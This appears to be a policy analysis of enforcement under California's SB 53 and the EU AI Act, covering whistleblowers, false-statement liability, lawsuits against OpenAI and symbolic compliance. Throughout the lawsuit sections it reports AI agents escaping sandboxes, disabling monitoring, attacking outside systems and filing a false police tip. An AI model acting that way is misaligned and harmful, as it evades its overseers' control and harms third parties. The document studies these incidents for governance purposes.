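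When the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employee" to include most staff whose work relates to safety, or only part of the safety team. Employees won't know which reading applies when they decide whether to call the Attorney General.

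A vague framework makes violations harder to detect as well as to punish. Any employee is protected when reporting that the developer skipped specific tests it had promised. But if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing, there may be no violation to report, and an employee outside the safety team could have no protection.

Contractors have neither form of protection. An earlier version of the bill covered them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the September 2025 amendments removed them. This gap is serious because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and test for dangerous capabilities. LawAI also notes that evaluation companies have no protection from retaliation if they help a government investigation, although a contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

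The reasons for the change are unclear. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener about them just after the bill passed, he said he couldn't recall the details. Winshell also quotes a defender of limited coverage, who argues that protecting too many people would increase unfair use of the law and endanger trade secrets. Those risks are a reason to restrict where people may take confidential information, which SB 53 already does by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press. They hardly justify excluding the contractors who run the tests.

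Covered employees have fairly strong remedies. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can order temporary relief during the case, and employees who win can recover legal fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, about six seconds of revenue for the $50 billion company, so the deterrent comes almost entirely from the employee's lawsuit.

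Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need such a channel and a notice of their rights. In the example, the channel may be more useful than the Attorney General's hotline, because a director who learns about the missing tests on Wednesday can still stop a release on Friday.

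### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can find out much more without an insider's help. Its powers, which the Commission holds and exercises through the office, normally escalate in this order:

1. **Requests for information (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance.
2. **Model evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or to the source code.
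3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. **Withdrawal from the market (Article 93).** In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
5. **Fines (Article 101).** The 3 percent limit applies to intentional or negligent breaches.

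Lawfare gives a lower cap of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or access, but *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) correctly explains that Article 101 covers these failures too, along with false or misleading answers. A company that hides its test records therefore risks as large a fine as one that skipped the tests.

Withdrawal could cost more than any fine. If the $50 billion company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and lost all of it for three months, it would forgo $2.5 billion. More than an 8 percent chance of that loss would outweigh the $200 million gain. The chance is surely lower for a single week of skipped testing, because the Commission would have to justify withdrawal in court if the company appealed, and European customers would also suffer.

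### Staff and trade politics

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. The organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Thirty-eight safety staff can read model reports and question a handful of companies. Investigating an incident takes much more work, and the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face agents had to leave most of the analysis to an AI model. The AI Office can draw on the scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June, and on a new lead scientific adviser. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to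 Cornelißen. California has less access than this, though the AI Office may learn little about loss of control from ENISA's tests.

The office is not independent of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), Help Net Security expected the new powers to add to tension with American AI companies. National data protection authorities, by contrast, are guaranteed independence by law, but enforcement divided among 27 countries has been slow and uneven.

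A commissioner could therefore hold back an AI fine to protect a tariff deal, and outsiders might never learn why. The Google decision is evidence that American threats don't always work, but it concerned competition in digital markets, where the Commission has decades of experience and a large staff. Officials enforcing an untested AI safety law have more legal excuses for caution.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

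Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These demands were mild, because the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering.

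The Commission did not name the recipients. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some providers received no request because they were already in close talks with the office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) had written that such talks might intensify after August.

On 11 September, after more incidents became public, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). According to Euronews, cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

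According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Complete answers would tell the Commission about near misses that OpenAI and Anthropic never had to report to California.

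Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these powers, and the companies can still argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing.

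### Four months without a fine

EU fines take much longer than four months, so it would be unfair to conclude from this that the AI Act is ineffective. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within four months, but it did not impose its first fine under that law, €120 million on X, until December 2025, some 27 months after the duties began. The first fines under the Digital Markets Act, on Apple and Meta, came sooner, 13 months after its main duties began to apply in March 2024.

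At those speeds, the first fine for a general-purpose model would arrive between September 2027 and November 2028. Even a determined regulator would have fined nobody by now, so the lack of a fine is almost no evidence of whether the AI Office is determined or timid. The requests are better evidence. If the Commission opens formal investigations in December or January, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X.

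The delay weakens the financial deterrent only a little. If the $50 billion company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $1.5 billion fine 27 months away is worth about $1.2 billion today, and the probability needed to deter it rises from 13 to about 17 percent. The delay harms safety more, because at its recent pace OpenAI would release about nine more flagship models before a fine that took as long as the one on X.

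The same defence doesn't work for California's law. More time might give the state's Attorney General better evidence and more staff, but the maximum penalty would still be $1 million per violation. The European Commission could order an evaluation or extract binding commitments from OpenAI or Anthropic long before it is ready to fine them, so either step would be an early sign of enforcement to watch for.

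## Liability for misdescribing safety practices

SB 53's penalties are too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise. Defenders of disclosure argue that a developer still has to follow the safety practices it describes if it wants to stay out of court. The law requires it to describe those practices publicly, and lying about them is illegal under both SB 53 and older laws with heavier consequences.

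The legislature chose the topics, but each developer decides how much to say about them. A developer will be held liable for a false statement only if someone notices it and can prove it was false. If a developer stops following a practice it described, it can change the description instead of resuming the practice.

A false description also differs from a broken promise. If a company writes that it runs all its dangerous tests in isolated environments, that is false if one test ran somewhere else. But a company that promises to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous, and later carries on, may have meant the promise when it made it. Fraud law generally treats a promise as false only if the speaker never intended to keep it. SB 53 fills part of this gap, because the penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists failing to follow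 the framework as a separate violation, but this doesn't cover promises made outside the framework.

### SB 53's ban on false statements

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Neither prohibition mentions a particular kind of document, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break the law as easily as one in a transparency report.

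The first part is narrow because the statute limits "catastrophic risk" to mass casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If a company falsely claimed that staff watched every test around the clock, the Attorney General would have to connect the claim to harm on that scale. The company could respond that the claim concerned ordinary computer security.

The ban also exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim gets no protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exemption among the changes that softened the bill. The exemption is defensible because tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, and a company penalised for every honest mistake would publish as little as it could. But the most important disputes depend on expert judgement, where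 a company can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding basis for what it said.

The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework could still face a penalty for failing to follow it.

LawAI counts employees' new ability to report misleading claims about a framework among the law's main successes.

### Older laws against deception

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on its statements, and the law has no good-faith exemption like SB 53's. Because the ban on unlawful practices lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes, a breach of SB 53 could itself count as unfair competition.

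The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Its record on privacy policies is the closest precedent for safety frameworks. Since the late 1990s, the agency has treated companies' published privacy policies as promises and brought cases over broken ones. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. However, only the agency can enforce section 5, and in 2026 it was working on a policy to limit state AI laws.

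States have similar statutes. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state also wants the court to declare the marketing of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users rather than catastrophic risk.

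Under securities law, a company that misleads investors can owe them damages if the misstatement was material. Investors normally have to prove that it was intentional or reckless, but not if it was in the documents for a public share offering, so exaggerating is unusually risky when a company goes public. Abrams (2025), writing for readers interested in the liability of directors and officers, describes SB 53 as requiring reporting on internal controls, a kind of statement that investors' lawyers know well from accounting cases.

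A company can satisfy securities law by warning investors about a risk without reducing it. Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning protects Anthropic against claims by investors without helping the people an incident would hurt.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must show | Main remedy |
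|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Attorney General | A materially false or misleading statement outside the good-faith exemption, or a breach of the framework | Penalty |
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | For deception, a statement likely to mislead the public | Court orders, restitution; penalties only for public prosecutors |
| California public nuisance law | Mainly public officials | Substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Order to end the nuisance |
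| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Order, then penalties for breaching it |
| Securities law | Investors and the federal securities regulator | A material misstatement, usually with intent or recklessness | Damages and penalties |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

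OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first to receive that rating. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. It replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

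Several people who follow OpenAI rejected that reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test and relies on proxies.

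The critics' best point is that OpenAI did not explain what the wording meant until the safety report it published with the model, when it already needed the explanation to justify the release. It could have clarified the framework beforehand, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

In court, OpenAI could have used the good-faith exemption to defend its statements about compliance, but that defence wouldn't have settled whether the company had followed its framework. A judge would have had to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether ambiguous wording should be read against the company that wrote it.

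The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often keep investigations secret for good reasons, but other developers learned nothing from this response about how much ambiguity the state would tolerate.

### Whether OpenAI passed its "critical" threshold

The second dispute followed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level above "high". In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches that level, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified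 adequate safeguards.

In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), Calvin thought the unreleased model had met the definition, and Johnston said it would under a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer the question, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

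Johnston also saw how OpenAI could dispute his reading. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have shown the most severe kind, such as taking control of the core of an operating system. The pledge is also weak because, as worded, it ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which requires much less than building and testing them.

The incident did weaken the defence OpenAI gave in February. OpenAI's agents had worked independently for days, so the company could hardly claim that these models lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

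Two weeks later OpenAI did roughly what its policy promised, though for a different model. On 7 August it paused work on the unreleased Astra and moved it into isolated testing because it could not rule out the critical level (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*). No OpenAI model had received that rating before, so the company had evidently not given it to the models behind the intrusion. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

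This pause is some of the best evidence that a published policy can change what a developer does. But it is poor evidence that SB 53 has this effect, because OpenAI regards the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, and its legal framework contains no pledge to halt. OpenAI might also have paused without any policy, since the whole industry was watching it at the time.

The Attorney General took no public position on the threshold. In September he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

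### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53. The complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to satisfy the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework sets out three risk tiers, but OpenAI had published no tier for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control, one of the risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework.

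OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the legal framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

This complaint looks stronger than the one in February because it rests on the document that OpenAI declared to be its SB 53 framework. However, the document's wording makes the case less clear-cut than the complaint suggests. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines none for harmful manipulation, and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also does not expressly promise to publish the tier that each model reaches.

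However, OpenAI also writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made a loss-of-control assessment of Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize that assessment in the model's transparency report. If it made none, its statement that it estimates these risks looks false, at least for that model. OpenAI would have to show that it published the substance of the assessment under another name, or that an assessment wasn't practicable even though it had just rated Astra the most dangerous model it had built for cyberattacks.

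The case would be a good first test of SB 53, since a court could decide most of it by comparing documents, without measuring any risk. The Attorney General's public announcements that autumn concerned the agents' attacks instead.

### The advocacy groups' suit against five developers

On 12 November, four advocacy groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two companies in Elon Musk's SpaceX group. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies only on that statute and seeks a court order rather than money.

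The groups list attacks and other unauthorised acts by AI agents, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent more such harm and "must be stopped".

The plaintiffs' case depends less on showing that the companies lied than on the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Altman on the end of the world, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly, and the insurance warning in Anthropic's share offering. The plaintiffs use these statements as evidence that the companies knew the dangers and carried on. In their view, an accurate published warning counts as an admission against the developer, an effect that the argument for disclosure doesn't anticipate.

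The suit faces serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it let a doctors' association count staff time diverted to countering an insurer's policy. Even if the groups qualify to sue, California judges can refuse to issue orders under this law that would require them to make complex economic policy, and deciding how five companies may develop AI comes close to that. A court could more easily write and supervise a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on machines with any route to the internet.

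### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC four days later. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53. Bonta could still rely on a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the remedies listed in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) don't include SB 53's own penalty.

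Much of the case is about misdescription. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. He claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, removed protections from experimental models, and kept testing despite signs that agents had already escaped.

OpenAI's legal framework shows how hard such a claim can be to prove. Its list of security measures includes "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. The agents got out of such an environment in July. OpenAI can answer that the sentence was true, since the environment existed and restricted their access, and that it never promised the restriction would hold. Bonta would reply that a reasonable reader takes the sentence to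 mean that the isolation works, and that OpenAI had evidence by late May that it didn't. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the overall impression counts, so he has a fair chance on this point.

He also accuses the company of hiding how often this happens. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the others, so leaving them out isn't necessarily deceptive, but it would be if OpenAI led people to think that the published list was complete.

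In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the accusation that the company obstructed the state's inquiries. If the accusation is accurate, even a prosecutor with a subpoena had trouble finding out whether OpenAI's public statements were true. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools, since a judge can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath.

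OpenAI has responded publicly but has not addressed the details. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by the industry's standards, but it is no defence to the charge that OpenAI misled people about those precautions.

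Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would come to about $400,000. If it counted every misleading message to a customer, they could reach hundreds of millions. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific containment measures that OpenAI couldn't revise the way it can revise its framework.

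The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. California officials have used nuisance law against a dangerous product before. After almost two decades of litigation, three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted despite knowing its hazards. But that paint was still on the walls of people's homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and that it has since fixed its test environments. Bonta will answer by pointing to the other incidents, including some that came to light after July.

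### The incentive to write vague frameworks

A lawyer who read both complaints would advise a developer to publish less. Bonta's suit draws on OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise, and the advocacy groups' suit cites executives' warnings as evidence. A precise promise also makes a breach easy to see. In August 2025, Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and explained that the rule wasn't meant for coding models. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account", nobody could have identified a breach.

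Loosely worded commitments are much harder for outsiders to check. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared a week after the update, the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on it all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and whether it broke SB 53 would depend on whether the error was material and whether the good-faith exemption applied.

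Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to the incentive, because its legal framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Such a framework is easy to follow, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows it, and the Illinois audit might reveal little.

Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the ban on false statements makes companies less willing to discuss catastrophic risk. Some replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another answer was that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law forces companies to say something detailed. That is the right condition, but SB 53 only partly requires such detail.

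A developer can't leave out required topics such as loss of control or the security of its weights, and it must summarise the results of its assessments for each model, but it can cover a topic in a sentence. Buyers are a limited check on vague descriptions, because a bank that wants details about security can get them privately under a confidentiality agreement. The bank will also ask more about its own data than about the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. Vague wording may even protect a developer from liability, since judges in American securities and consumer cases regularly dismiss claims over general assurances, such as a company's commitment to high ethical standards, on the ground that no reasonable person relies on them.

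The stronger pressure to be precise comes from the EU's code of practice and from companies' wish to be trusted. The code requires measurable tiers, which probably explains why OpenAI's legal framework has any. Companies can't earn much trust from customers, recruits and governments with a document that commits them to nothing, so their marketing staff and executives keep making specific claims about safety, mostly outside the legal framework, where the Unfair Competition Law applies in full.

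A legislature could remove most of the incentive to write vague plans by regulating developers' safety practices as well as how they describe them. If developers had to have reasonable safeguards, as New York's original RAISE Act required, a vague plan would offer little protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to include such a duty and to let agencies set formal standards, which could start from the industry's own best practices. A duty to be reasonable wouldn't require policymakers to define the best standards, so they could impose it even if technology changes too fast for them to do so, as the policy writer Dean Ball argues in an opposing view cited by Gallagher.

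A company that must act on what it finds also has a reason to look less hard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Better drafting wouldn't solve this problem, because a ban on false statements doesn't cover a conclusion that the company has persuaded itself to believe sincerely.

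### General law compared with SB 53

On the evidence of 2026, general law threatens OpenAI more than SB 53 does. Bonta's suit rests on an unfair competition law from the 1930s and a nuisance statute from 1872, and he could have brought it even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. Neither law has a compute or revenue threshold or requires a death, and both apply even to a model that only employees use. They can also lead to court orders and the surrender of profits.

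Compliance with SB 53 is unlikely to protect a developer from such a suit. Under California case law, another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 permits a developer to choose its own safeguards, but not to mislead people about them or let its agents break into other companies' computers.

General law is a clumsy constraint. Its standards are so broad that a developer can't work out from them how strong a test environment has to be, and a judge may take years to decide. The state also tends to use it after a public failure. The February complaint concerned a safeguard that may have been missing, but no one had yet been harmed, and no case was announced. The July attack led to an investigation and then a lawsuit. OpenAI strengthened its containment and monitoring in August, before Bonta announced his investigation,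 so neither the investigation nor the lawsuit can explain those changes.

SB 53 could make general law more effective by giving prosecutors a fixed set of statements to compare with a company's records. Prosecutors have brought privacy cases this way for decades, and many of the privacy policies they enforced existed only because a 2003 California law required websites to post them. For frontier AI, the clearest opportunity so far to bring such a case is over the missing loss-of-control assessment for Astra. Bonta could do so under SB 53 or general law without waiting for another attack.

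## Formal compliance without changed practice

A developer can publish a safety framework, file every report on time and stay out of court without changing how it trains or releases its models. This pattern has been common enough in other regulated industries that scholars have named it. Political scientists have asked whether legislators meant such laws to work, and sociologists have studied what organisations do once they must show that they comply.

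### Symbolic legislation

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that many regulatory laws reassure a worried but unorganised public that somebody is dealing with the problem, while most of the tangible benefits go to the organised groups that the laws are supposed to restrain. His explanation was that these groups keep watching how officials apply a law after the public has lost interest.

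The legal scholar John Dwyer described a more specific kind of symbolic legislation in 1990. His main example was a section of the US Clean Air Act that required limits on hazardous air pollutants that protected health with an "ample margin of safety". Some of these pollutants have no known safe dose, so enforcing the section literally could have closed whole industries. Legislators took credit for refusing to trade lives for money and left the Environmental Protection Agency with a duty it couldn't carry out. The agency regulated only seven pollutants in 20 years.

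A law is symbolic if its supporters get most of what they want from passing it and could have foreseen that it lacked the means to achieve its stated purpose. A weak law requires little, and those requirements may well be met. A badly enforced law has achievable requirements, but the agency in charge lacks the staff or the will to enforce them. The same law can be all three at once, and telling them apart takes some evidence of what legislators knew when they voted.

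SB 53 is nearly the reverse of Dwyer's example, since it demands little and developers can easily comply fully. Newsom also admitted that it did only a little, so "weak" describes it better. Murray Edelman's account would fit if the law had convinced Californians that the state now controls catastrophic risk, but it would take opinion surveys to establish that. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is closer to Dwyer's pattern, since it leaves the AI Office to work out how much systemic risk is too much.

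### Decoupling and its two gaps

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 how an organisation can conform without changing how it works. Organisations need the approval of governments, funders and professional bodies, so they adopt the departments and procedures that these outsiders consider proper, whether or not those structures help with the work. When the formal structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation separates the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids inspecting its own work closely. Schools, for example, control in detail who may teach and which pupils belong in which grade, but rarely check what happens in the classroom.

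American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do, so employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, and her colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over time.

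*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between practice and purpose. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for the ability to help build a biological weapon. If it skips the test, its practice departs from its policy. If it runs a test that would miss the ability, its practice matches its policy but doesn't serve the purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that growing demands for accountability push organisations to align their practices with their policies, which makes the gap between practice and purpose more important.

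SB 53 puts pressure on a developer to make its practice match its framework. The developer can respond by following its framework or by writing one that describes what it already does.

Companies can decouple formal policy from practice without intending to. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Managers who knew much more than outsiders decoupled on purpose if they thought it served their interests. Inconsistent behaviour also emerged without anyone planning it when outsiders wanted conflicting things. Both conditions apply to frontier developers, who know far more than their regulators and face investors who want speed and safety groups that want restraint.

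### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an AI law with a few years of evidence behind it. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers, of which 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice, less than 5 percent in each case.

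The students could not tell how many of the employers with missing audits were breaking the law. Each employer has wide discretion to decide whether its software falls under the law, so a missing audit might mean a violation, a narrow reading of the definition or no such software at all.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later audited the city's enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and that the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

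These numbers are better evidence of a badly drawn scope and poor enforcement than of a law that nobody meant to work. Frontier developers would also avoid the law less than the numbers suggest, because OpenAI can't quietly decide that a law doesn't apply to it, as one employer among thousands can. The leading American developers have all published frameworks. But the regulated company still makes the key judgement in both cases, since New York's employers decide whether the law covers their tool and a frontier developer decides whether its model has become dangerous.

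### Evidence on rules that require a plan

The best evidence against the decoupling view comes from factory pollution laws. In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws that required plants to review their production processes and plan how to reduce toxic pollution, without prescribing methods or how much to cut. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others and did more to prevent pollution at its source. According to later summaries of Bennear's work, the extra reduction was nearly 30 percent but disappeared after about six years.

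So a duty to plan changed what factories did, at least for a while, even though the Massachusetts law didn't require companies to carry out their plans. Planning probably led managers to notice low-cost savings, such as using less of a solvent. These savings run out, which would explain why the effect faded.

Plants report their own releases, so part of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

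Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, did worse. The American chemical industry's trade association runs it and requires members to assess accident risks and write emergency plans (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The lack of legal compulsion may explain this, but companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members from the start.

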